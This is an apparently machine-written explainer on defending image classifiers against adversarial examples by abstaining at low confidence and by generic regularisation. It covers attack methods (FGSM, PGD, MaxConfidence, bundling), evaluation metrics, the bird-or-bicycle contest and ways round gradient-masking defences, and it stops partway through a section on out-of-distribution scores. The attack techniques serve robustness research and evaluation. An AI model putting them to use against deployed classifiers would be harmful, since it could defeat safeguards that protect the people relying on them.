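# Confidence thresholding and generic regularisation as defences against unanticipated inputs

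## The idea of refusing unusual inputs

An ordinary image classifier gives every picture it receives one label from a fixed list, even if the picture shows something that is not on the list or somebody has altered it to produce a wrong answer. Two measures that require fairly few resources might limit the resulting errors. The first, *confidence thresholding*, lets the classifier *abstain*, or return no prediction, when its confidence in its best guess falls below a set level. The second, *generic regularisation*, is a training penalty or a treatment of the training data that is not based on any specific attack. Both appeal to people who worry about *unanticipated attacks*, a term for attacks of a kind that nobody used in designing, training or tuning the defence.

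### From logits to a refusal

The last layer of a neural-network classifier computes one number for each class. These numbers, the *logits*, can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes computes the logits 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by the total, 23.8, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The *confidence* is the probability of the top class, here 0.84 for cat. The model answers "cat" if the *threshold* is 0.8 but abstains if it is 0.9. A higher threshold stops more mistakes but lowers *coverage*, the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers.

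Two properties of softmax matter for this scheme. First, the probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Second, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so anything that widens those gaps raises confidence, whether or not the input contains more evidence. For example, doubling the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the ranking of the classes.

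A network can therefore assign high confidence to meaningless inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. It erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. Given that average, a threshold of 0.9 would still have accepted more than a quarter of the errors.

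### Adversarial examples and threat models

Unlike noise, which is accidental, an *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow (2018) prefers this definition to the others in use in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture at a security workshop. The definition does not require a small change to an existing input, or any change at all. Goodfellow's example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision system tagged only as "material".

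Most research has studied something narrower, the *norm-bounded perturbation*. The attacker takes a clean input $x$ and adds a change $\eta$ whose size, by a chosen measure, stays under a limit $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any one pixel, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the changes to all pixels, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. A quick way to find a damaging $\eta$ under the $\ell_\infty$ limit is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

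$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the true label. Each pixel changes by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. In the paper's best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel switched the model's classification from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

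They attribute so large an effect to networks behaving almost linearly. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the attack shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the change to each stays invisible. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at $\epsilon = 0.007$ the shift is about a thousand times the average weight. The shift carries through to the logits, so the attack that changes the label can also raise the confidence. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for models that may abstain, and concluded that nobody could yet get protection simply by trusting a model only when it is highly confident.

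Researchers use the norm limit so that they can score a classifier on altered pictures without paying people to label each one, which would be slow. If an altered picture is close enough to a labelled one, the old label still applies. Goodfellow called the resulting exercise a toy game, useful for basic research, and warned that real attackers have no reason to stay inside the norm ball (the set of inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original). For example, an attacker who sticks patches on a stop sign goes outside it.

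Any claim of robustness therefore needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. In the "white box" setting the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in "black box" settings their knowledge is incomplete to varying degrees. Whether the attacker or the defender commits first matters even more. If the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and adapt to it, which Goodfellow gave as the main reason the problem remained unsolved. When an attack is unanticipated, the defender has committed first and has also guessed wrong about which changes the attacker may make.

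### Why training on one attack protects narrowly

*Adversarial training* means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within an allowed set $S$ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even in this worst case, which is the outer minimum. In practice the inner step uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient-sign steps and after each one moves the result back inside $S$ if it has left. Against the strongest attacks the team tried, their MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy and their network for CIFAR-10, a set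 of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still describes the method as the most reliable defence.

The formula's guarantee applies only to $S$. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) lists simple ways to get around the MNIST network: add a constant to every pixel, rotate the image by 20 degrees before attacking it, or flip five pixels at random. The companion CIFAR-10 network classified unrecognisable images with maximum confidence, so a confidence threshold cannot reject them.

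Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used a made-up task to show why such failures can be unavoidable. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. Another $d$ features are weak, each mostly noise but with an average shifted towards the label by $\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, that shift is 0.02. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may move every feature by 0.04 cannot flip its answer, but an $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can, by using the whole budget on that feature. If the classifier instead adds up the weak features, their sum averages 200 in the direction of the label. The $\ell_1$ attacker can change that sum by at most 2, but the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift it by 400, turning the average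 from 200 to $-200$.

Each classifier resists one attacker by relying on what the other attacker can destroy. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over both attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved nearly the same for $\ell_\infty$ noise paired with rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that the task is far simpler than real data. The conflict looks milder on real images, where networks they trained on several attacks at once usually made 5 to 10% more errors on each attack than networks trained on that attack alone.

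In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how much protection adversarial training gives against unseen attacks. They tested 48 adversarially trained networks on six held-out attacks, including artificial fog and snow optimised to do the most harm. Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy achievable by training on that attack, so 100 means the two are equal. An undefended network averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Training against moderate $\ell_\infty$ perturbations ($\epsilon = 4$ on their scale) raised the average to 42.3. Training against much larger ones ($\epsilon = 32$) raised the score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the six unseen attacks fell to 31.8. Testing only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have shown an improvement and missed this decline. Protection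 still carried over in part, since 31.8 is more than twice the undefended average and $\ell_2$ training reached 50.7.

Newer results follow the same pattern. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) kept the norm fixed and changed only the size of the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 network trained at a limit of 1/255 per pixel scored 86.8% against attacks of that size and 20.5% against attacks at 8/255. An undefended network scored 95.1% on clean images and zero at 8/255. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training malware detectors against MalGuise, a tree-search attack, gave no robustness to PGD, and that training against PGD gave no consistent robustness to MalGuise. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training text-scoring models on word-level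 changes often had weak, mixed or harmful effects on their resistance to inserted passages.

### Goodfellow's case for indirect methods

Goodfellow's keynote came early in this run of results and proposed a research programme based on the failures then known. He had hoped that researchers would play the norm-ball game, find something simple that won it, and discover that it also worked on the inputs nobody could measure. His tentative candidate was Bayesian deep networks, which keep a range of plausible parameter values and can express doubt when their predictions disagree. Such a method would win by fixing some underlying fault, and the norm ball would just be a convenient way to observe the improvement.

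The game went otherwise. The best scores came from optimising the measured quantity directly, as adversarial training does. Certified defences, which prove that no perturbation within a given ball can change the answer, did the same thing with proofs. Neither approach carried over outside the ball, and the certificates could not, since each one refers to a particular ball. (Goodfellow put this more flatly than the later measurements by Kang and colleagues support.)

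He therefore proposed looking for *indirect methods*, which improve robustness without optimising any definition of error under attack. He knew of only a few, such as label smoothing and logit squeezing, but thought such methods were the most likely to generalise beyond a specific attack because nobody had tuned them to one. In the same lecture he listed properties that a security engineer should want from a model even when the total volume of errors stays the same. One was lower confidence on mistakes, which can help a confidence threshold reject them.

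The argument is sound but limited. If a method never used the measured attack, its score on that attack is fairer evidence about attacks nobody has measured, but that is no reason to expect a high score, and the record in 2018 was poor. Goodfellow himself reported that dropout, which switches off random units during training, seemed to give no adversarial robustness, and that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, helped only at strengths that spoiled accuracy on clean data. In the 2014 experiments, an attack fooled an undefended MNIST network 89.4% of the time and networks trained with random pixel noise 86.2% or 90.4% of the time, depending on the noise. Adversarial training cut the figure to 17.9%, though the remaining mistakes had an average confidence of 81.4%.

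Some researchers thought the field had given up on regularisation too soon. In the usual account, adversarial examples cause confident errors. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, reversed this and argued that an overconfident model is more likely to be vulnerable. They blamed the growth of network capacity without matching growth in regularisation or datasets. Kang and colleagues' measurements also include a modest positive result for AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations and is not designed for any particular attack. It raised a standard network's average score over the six unseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy. Adversarial training did much better on the same attacks, but a gain of this kind is what Goodfellow's programme would lead us to expect.

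### Two hypotheses

Refusing unusual inputs as a defence against unanticipated attacks rests on two hypotheses, and they can fail separately.

**Unanticipated attacks look unusual to the model.** An input is unusual here if its confidence, or some other score, falls below a threshold that most ordinary inputs clear. The panda example is evidence against this for standard networks, but some models do behave as hoped. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. Under attack it was wrong on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise poorly, though, and the deeper versions the team tried could not fit even the training data well. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) later provided more practical evidence. It found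 that the confidence of adversarially trained models can help to reject wrong answers, including some under attack, although the models seemed to overfit the attacks used in training.

The hypothesis would be refuted if an attacker could reliably cause *confident mistakes*, wrong answers given when the model could have abstained, at a threshold that still leaves useful coverage. The attacker must know the abstention rule and try to beat it. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail by subtly breaking it, so success against old attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. The attacker also doesn't need many mistakes. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) calculated that an attacker facing a fixed model with a 2% error rate needs about 50 tries to find one mistake and can then repeat it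 indefinitely. Abstaining lowers the error rate and lengthens the search, but unless the rate reaches zero, the attacker can still find a mistake and repeat it. He expected thresholding to be one necessary part of a defence among several.

The hypothesis is that generic regularisation makes such attacks look unusual. The natural test is to train the same network with and without the penalty, set each threshold so that both versions answer the same share of ordinary inputs, and attack both. If the regularised network makes as many confident mistakes as the plain one, the hypothesis fails. The share answered has to match because many penalties lower confidence on all inputs. If confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.80 on ordinary pictures and from 0.97 to 0.75 on attacked ones, the threshold has to come down too, and the model refuses the same pictures as before.

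*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) reports that adding a penalty to adversarial training improves results on unseen attacks. This regulariser does not bear on the hypothesis, because it measures how much the model varies across the perturbations of a chosen threat model and so requires specifying an attack.

A defence can also appear to reduce confident mistakes when it has only deprived the attacker of a useful gradient for finding them. This is called *gradient masking*, and a penalty on the logits could plausibly cause it. One way to check is to build adversarial examples on a different model and test them on the regularised one, since this attack needs no gradient from the defended model.

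## Defining success and testing a model that may refuse

A model that refuses every picture never makes a mistake, so any test of a model that may refuse has to limit how often it does. Brown and colleagues set such a limit in the contest they proposed in 2018. They also defined success very strictly, so that a model would fail if any attacker, using any picture, got it to make even one confident mistake.

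### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In the contest that Brown and Olsson (2018) describe in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, defenders submit a program that takes a picture and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Brown and colleagues picked this task because people can easily agree on the right answer and modern networks can score perfectly on ordinary test pictures, which leaves the attacker as the main source of errors. Attackers get the source code, the training code and the trained model. They may send anything they like, and Brown and Olsson suggest new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models.

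Because such pictures have no labelled original, at least three judges look at each submission, and a single doubtful judge is enough to reject it. The bird or bicycle must be real, complete and unobstructed, and must fill at least half of the image. These rules favour the defender, since an attacker cannot win with a bird riding a bicycle or a speck in an aerial photograph. Write $V$ for the set of pictures that pass the judges, $y(x)$ for the label they agree on, and $\bot$ for abstaining. A defence $g$ succeeds if

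$$g(x)\in\{y(x),\bot\}\quad\text{for every } x\in V$$

The model may abstain on every attacking picture, by any mechanism its designers choose. It has to give answers on a private set of clean pictures, but the proposal defines this requirement inconsistently, as 80% accuracy in one place, abstention on at most 20% of the set in another, and perfect accuracy on 80% of it in a third. A model that answers every clean picture and gets 15% of them wrong would meet the 80% accuracy rule, although it makes confident mistakes without any attacker. Perfect accuracy on 80% of the set fits the purpose of the contest best.

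A review board puts a small bounty on the defences it thinks could win, which Brown and colleagues call *staking*. A team may also pay to stake its own entry. The first defence to survive for 90 days after staking takes half of the prize pool, and attackers compete for the other half. The organisers publish each week's attacks, and every new defence must withstand all earlier attacks before it may enter. An attacker can prove that a defence has failed with a single picture. Surviving for 90 days is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because it shows only that the people who tried to break it found no such picture, and the number who try depends on the prize.

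This threat model allows far more images than a norm limit does. Brown and colleagues compared the number of possible images of 229 by 229 pixels with the number close to a test picture in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A pixel can take 256 values, of which about 32 lie within their limit. Each of the 52,441 pixels therefore reduces the share of images within the limit by a factor of eight, and the neighbourhoods of all 40,152 test pictures together contain almost none of the possible images. This count somewhat overstates the difference, since nearly all the remaining images are static that no judge would call a bird.

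### What became of it

Brown and Olsson announced the contest on 13 September 2018, starting with a warm-up in which defenders faced three fixed attacks. The spatial attack tries rotations and shifts on a grid. SPSA stays inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball and estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at slightly shifted inputs. The boundary attack sees only the model's decisions and looks for a small $\ell_2$ change. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these accuracies, all at 80% coverage:

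| Entry | Date | Clean | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended network, trained on birds and bicycles | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | Jan 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

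Letting the undefended networks leave a fifth of the images unanswered barely helped them against SPSA and the boundary attack. An adversarially trained network also did badly on a two-digit version of MNIST, scoring 19.6% under SPSA and zero under the other two attacks.

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the entry with perfect scores. According to the notes accompanying its code, *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, they started from a network trained on ImageNet with a local linearity regulariser, a penalty that keeps the loss close to a straight-line approximation around each training picture. They then trained it adversarially on the contest's birds and bicycles. Because they trained the network on attacks and could study the contest's attacks beforehand, its score is poor evidence of how it would handle unanticipated ones. Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries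 to overfit in this way, and planned the open contest partly for that reason.

By April 2020 the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the project page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The full contest seems never to have launched. A listing updated in December 2025 shows no changes to Brown and colleagues' repository after 17 September 2020. Evidence about models that can refuse must therefore come from tests with weaker definitions of success.

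### Error rates when the model may abstain

Most of those tests still use labelled pictures and norm-bounded changes, and report a rate. They treat refusals in different ways, which greatly affects the result. The ten invented inputs below show the differences. The attacker may apply any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$, here all changes up to size $\epsilon$, including no change. The last column assumes a threshold of 0.6.

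| Input | Clean answer | Clean confidence | Highest wrong-class confidence under attack | Smallest change that causes a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.30 | $0.9\epsilon$ |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.40 | $0.8\epsilon$ |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.45 | $0.6\epsilon$ |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.55 | $0.2\epsilon$ |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.70 | $0.5\epsilon$ |
| 6 | right | 0.92 | 0.85 | $0.7\epsilon$ |
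| 7 | right | 0.85 | 0.95 | $0.3\epsilon$ |
| 8 | right | 0.75 | 0.50 | $0.1\epsilon$ |
| 9 | right | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.90 | $0.2\epsilon$ |

Suppose also that no allowed change makes the model more confident in a right answer than it was on the clean input.

**Success and failure rates.** Goodfellow, Yao Qin and David Berthelot proposed in 2018 to report two numbers for each threshold $\tau$. The success rate is the share of clean inputs that the model answers correctly. The failure rate is the share of inputs for which the attacker can obtain a wrong answer that the model does not refuse. Here $g(x)$ is the model's answer, or $\bot$ if its confidence is below $\tau$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

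$$\text{success}(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=y_i]$$

$$\text{failure}(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i+\delta)\notin\{y_i,\bot\}]$$

At a threshold of 0.6 the toy model answers inputs 1 to 8 correctly, a success rate of 80%. The attacker gets past the threshold on inputs 5, 6, 7 and 10, a failure rate of 40%. Other thresholds give other pairs:

| Threshold | Success on clean inputs | Failure under attack |
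|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.96 | 40% | 0% |

Plotting these pairs gives a *success-fail curve*, which lets us compare two models' failure rates at the same success rate. A penalty that lowers every confidence without changing how the inputs rank by confidence leaves the curve unchanged. A failure rate of zero means little by itself, since the model in the bottom row reaches it by refusing more than half of the clean inputs.

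**Confidence-thresholded robust error.** Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, divide by the inputs that can get past the threshold at all, in clean or altered form:

$$\text{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i+\delta)\notin\{y_i,\bot\}]}{\sum_i \max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i+\delta)\neq\bot]}$$

At a threshold of 0.6, the numerator is 4, as before. Input 9 never passes, so the denominator is 9 and the error is 44%. Because refused inputs are not counted, a designer could improve the score by refusing difficult ones. Stutz and colleagues prevent this by fixing the threshold beforehand so that it keeps at least 99% of the clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. The toy model classifies nine inputs correctly and must keep them all, so the threshold has to drop to 0.55. Every input then passes in some form, the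 attacker succeeds on five, and the error is 50%.

Under **robust error with rejection**, which some papers call robust error with detection, the model must answer the clean input correctly, but on altered versions it may either answer correctly or abstain.

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\delta\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i)\neq y_i\ \text{ or }\ g(x_i+\delta)\notin\{y_i,\bot\}\big]$$

At a threshold of 0.6, the errors are inputs 5, 6, 7 and 10 as before, plus input 9, which the model refuses when clean, so the error rate is 50%. A designer can't improve this measure by refusing difficult clean inputs, so it is a fair single number to report when there is no room for a curve.

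**Rejection loss.** All the measures so far let the model refuse an altered input at no cost, however small the alteration. Inputs 4 and 8 show the weakness. A change of a fifth or a tenth of $\epsilon$ is enough to make the model refuse them, and changes that small can come from a camera's noise or a compressed file. A rejection loss $\ell$ charges for a refusal according to the size of the change, with a charge of 1 at zero that falls as the change grows:

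$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{\delta\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}[g(x_i+\delta)\notin\{y_i,\bot\}]+\ell(\|\delta\|)\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i+\delta)=\bot]\Big)$$

If $\ell$ is 1 for changes up to a quarter of $\epsilon$ and 0 beyond that, inputs 4 and 8 are added to the five errors above, for a total of 70%. If $\ell$ instead falls linearly from 1 to 0, inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and the total is 74%. If $\ell$ is 1 for unaltered inputs and 0 for all others, the formula reduces to robust error with rejection, which is 50%.

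The same model under the same attack at the same threshold scores from 40% to 74% depending on how success is measured, so figures from papers that use different measures can't be compared.

The choice also determines which attacks a test can detect. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes an attack called ACE that changes a model's confidences but leaves every predicted label unchanged. Take input 10, with a threshold of 0.8. Before the attack, the model is wrong about it but only 70% confident, so it abstains. The attacker raises the confidence to 0.90, and the model's mistake is accepted. A test that attacks only correctly classified inputs would leave input 10 out. An attacker can also lower the confidence of a right answer until the model refuses it, which doesn't add to the failure rate and shows up only under a rejection loss. Whether such refusals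 matter depends on the use. A photo-sorting program can refuse a picture harmlessly, but an attacker may only want a car's vision system to stop answering.

### Maximising the wrong class

The fourth column of the toy table gave the highest confidence an attacker could produce in a wrong class. On a real network, finding that value requires a search. The standard attack instead raises the training loss, usually the cross-entropy loss $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. It therefore lowers the true class's probability regardless of how the rest is distributed among the wrong classes.

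Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the attacker has found two altered versions of a picture. In the first, the true class has a probability of 0.05 and the best wrong class has 0.35, with the rest spread over other classes. In the second, the true class has 0.20 and one wrong class has 0.80. The loss is 3.0 for the first version and 1.6 for the second, so the standard attack selects the first. The model refuses it, and the evaluator records a successful defence, although the second version would have passed the threshold as a confident mistake.

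The MaxConfidence attack of Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot avoids this by aiming at each wrong class in turn. For every class $k$ other than the true class $y$, it searches for the change that makes $p_k$ as large as possible, and then it keeps the best result:

$$m(x)=\max_{k\neq y}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ p_k(x+\delta)$$

One attack run is enough to test every threshold above one half. Here $m(x)$ is the highest probability that any allowed change to $x$ gives to a wrong class. If $m(x)$ reaches the threshold, that wrong class has more than half of the probability, so it is the top class and the attacker has a confident mistake. If $m(x)$ falls short, no allowed change can produce one. The attacker therefore does not need to know which threshold the defender chose, and the evaluator can draw the whole success-fail curve from one list of $m(x)$ values.

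The argument fails for thresholds below one half. With a threshold of 0.4, one change might give a wrong class 0.45 and the true class 0.55, so the model still answers correctly. Another might give them 0.42 and 0.30, so the model's wrong answer is accepted. MaxConfidence would keep the first change, because 0.45 is higher than 0.42, and miss the mistake.

The guarantee also depends on the search. According to the documentation for the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library for testing defences, the attack achieves the optimal failure rate only "if the underlying optimizer is optimal", and no practical optimiser for deep networks is. A measured failure rate is therefore a lower bound on the optimal rate. The attack also takes a lot of computation, with nine searches per picture for ten classes and 999 for a thousand. Stutz and colleagues instead run a single search that raises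 the model's confidence in whichever wrong class currently scores highest. This takes less computation, but the search may get stuck on a class that scored highest early on.

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot tested simple defences with MaxConfidence and found that they did well on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that MNIST pixels are almost all black or white. An attack can usually change each pixel by at most 0.3, so black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white ones at or above 0.7. A network that learns to round its inputs can then undo most of the attack. Colour photographs have no such gap between pixel values. Good results on MNIST alone are therefore weak evidence for combining thresholds with generic regularisation.

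### Combining attacks

Each attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, so evaluators run several. Many papers then report the error rate under each attack and treat the highest as the worst case. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, shows that this can greatly understate the true rate. If a test has two pictures, and one attack fools the model only on picture A while another fools it only on picture B, the highest reported rate is 50%. Yet an attacker who tries both attacks on each picture succeeds every time. With $n$ pictures and $n$ attacks that each fool the model on a different picture, the highest reported rate is $1/n$ while the true rate is 100%.

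His remedy is *attack bundling*, which runs every attack on every input, keeps the best result for the attacker on each input, and only then takes the average. If the model can refuse, the best result is the wrong answer with the highest confidence. When computing time is limited, an attacker who knows the threshold can do better by leaving each input once a wrong answer exceeds the threshold and using the time on the remaining inputs.

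Bundling attacks, which means counting the most successful attack on each input, matters more for refusing models than for others, at least in the one comparison by Stutz and colleagues. They attacked two networks that read house numbers (the SVHN dataset), using seven methods and 84 restarts. Compared with the best single restart, bundling raised the thresholded robust error from 52.1% to 56.0% for the network given ordinary adversarial training, and from 23.6% to 39.1% for their own network, which was trained to be unsure near attacks. The refusing network's lead was therefore 16.9 points with bundling, compared with 28.5 points when only the best restart was counted.

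They take the need for so many restarts as a sign that their network is harder to fool. It also means that the search is harder, so the attack may have missed some mistakes. Their training makes confidence almost flat at the edge of the perturbation ball, which leaves little gradient for an attack to follow. To compensate, their attack discards any step that does not improve its objective, starts from the unaltered picture as well as from random points, and runs for up to 1,000 steps, where 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training. Even so, 39.1% is only a lower bound on the error rate.

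### Gradient masking

A defence can also defeat the search completely and still be full of mistakes. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to logit $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=y]$$

If we multiply the logits of the cat, dog and fox classifier (3, 1 and 0) by 100, the probability of "dog" becomes about $e^{-200}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The probabilities are now exactly 1, 0 and 0, so for a cat every component of the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. But the top class is the same as before for every input, so each adversarial example that fooled the old network also fools the new one, usually with more confidence. An attacker can get round this by dividing the logits by 100, or by working directly on the gap between the logits of the wrong and true classes.

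The effect does not need gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studied film-review classifiers under attacks that swap words or letters and use the model's confidence to guide the search. Rescaling a network's outputs to make it extremely confident or extremely unconfident disrupted this search and so raised accuracy under attack, though every predicted class stayed the same. Some networks trained for robustness were also extremely overconfident, and the paper attributes their apparent robustness to the same disruption. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to be unsure, because very low confidence can make a model look robust merely by disrupting the search.

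Brown and colleagues built a decoy to show how easily a defender could beat fixed attacks. It adds a little random noise to each picture and then replaces the model's outputs with 1 for the top class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps shifting the boundary that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the 0-or-1 outputs give SPSA no differences to measure, so both attacks fail completely. The spatial attack still works because it tries every rotation and shift in its grid. The decoy also gives every answer a confidence of 1, so no threshold could reject anything.

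The same mistake appears in published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that were claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge, and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. The study developed ways around each form. For example, if a defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients and use the real step otherwise. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

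### Checks on a weak evaluation

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Several cheap checks can catch a failing attack before publication, because some results are impossible if the attack works:

- With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can replace a bird with an ordinary picture of a bicycle that the model accepts. Judged by the original label, the failure rate must reach 100%, and if it stops short, the search is failing.
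- The failure rate can't fall as the limit grows, because the larger set of changes contains the smaller one.
- An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step.
- An attack with access to gradients should do at least as well as SPSA, or as random noise within the limit. If random points find mistakes that PGD misses, the gradients are misleading. CleverHans includes a noise attack partly for this reason.

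An evaluation can pass all of these checks and still be too weak, because they test the attack against general expectations and may miss something specific to the defence, such as a refusing model's rule for abstaining. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* tells evaluators to ask which attacks could possibly defeat the finished defence and to show that all of them fail. It calls an evaluation that does not attempt this fundamentally flawed. An attack that never tries to raise confidence in a wrong class would not meet that standard here, however many steps it runs.

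A more direct check, proposed in 2022, is to plant mistakes and see whether the attack finds them. The evaluator keeps most of the defended network but retrains its last layer to separate points very close to a test picture from a few points further out, all within the attacker's limit. This makes the points further out adversarial examples. If the attack cannot find a mistake in this altered network, its failure against the original is not evidence that the original is robust. The test would have exposed the weak evaluations in eleven of thirteen peer-reviewed papers already known to have them. If the model can refuse, the planted mistakes must also have confidence above the threshold. Otherwise, the attack could pass the test by finding wrong answers that the model would have refused to give.

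## Choosing a score for how unusual an input is

A model can use any number it computes from an input to decide whether to refuse it, and the most common choice is the probability of the top class. An input can be unusual because it lies between classes, like a badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9, or because it lies far from all of the training data, like a photograph of a teapot given to a digit reader. Top-class probability falls when an input is ambiguous, but it may stay the same or even rise as inputs get farther from the training data.

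A classifier with only two input numbers, $u$ and $v$, is enough to demonstrate this. Suppose the training points of class A cluster around $(2, 0)$ and those of class B around $(-2, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear classifier gives A the logit $u$ and B the logit $-u$, so its confidence is

$$\max_k p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2|u|}}$$

Confidence depends only on how far the point is from the line $u=0$ that separates the classes. It is 0.50 on the line and 0.98 at the centre of class A. It is still 0.98 at $(2, 10)$, ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster's centre, and at $(10, 0)$ it is within a few billionths of 1.

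### Five scores

The *energy* score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. It equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the top probability:

$$\log\sum_k e^{z_k}=z_{\max}-\log p_{\max}$$

Unlike softmax probabilities, energy depends on the overall size of the logits, so adding 5 to every logit raises it by 5. A low energy can therefore flag an input that provides little evidence for any class, even when one class scores well above the others.

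The *Mahalanobis* score measures distance from the training data directly. It uses the features $h(x)$, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits, and compares them with the average features $\mu_c$ of each class:

$$-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training features vary, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little.

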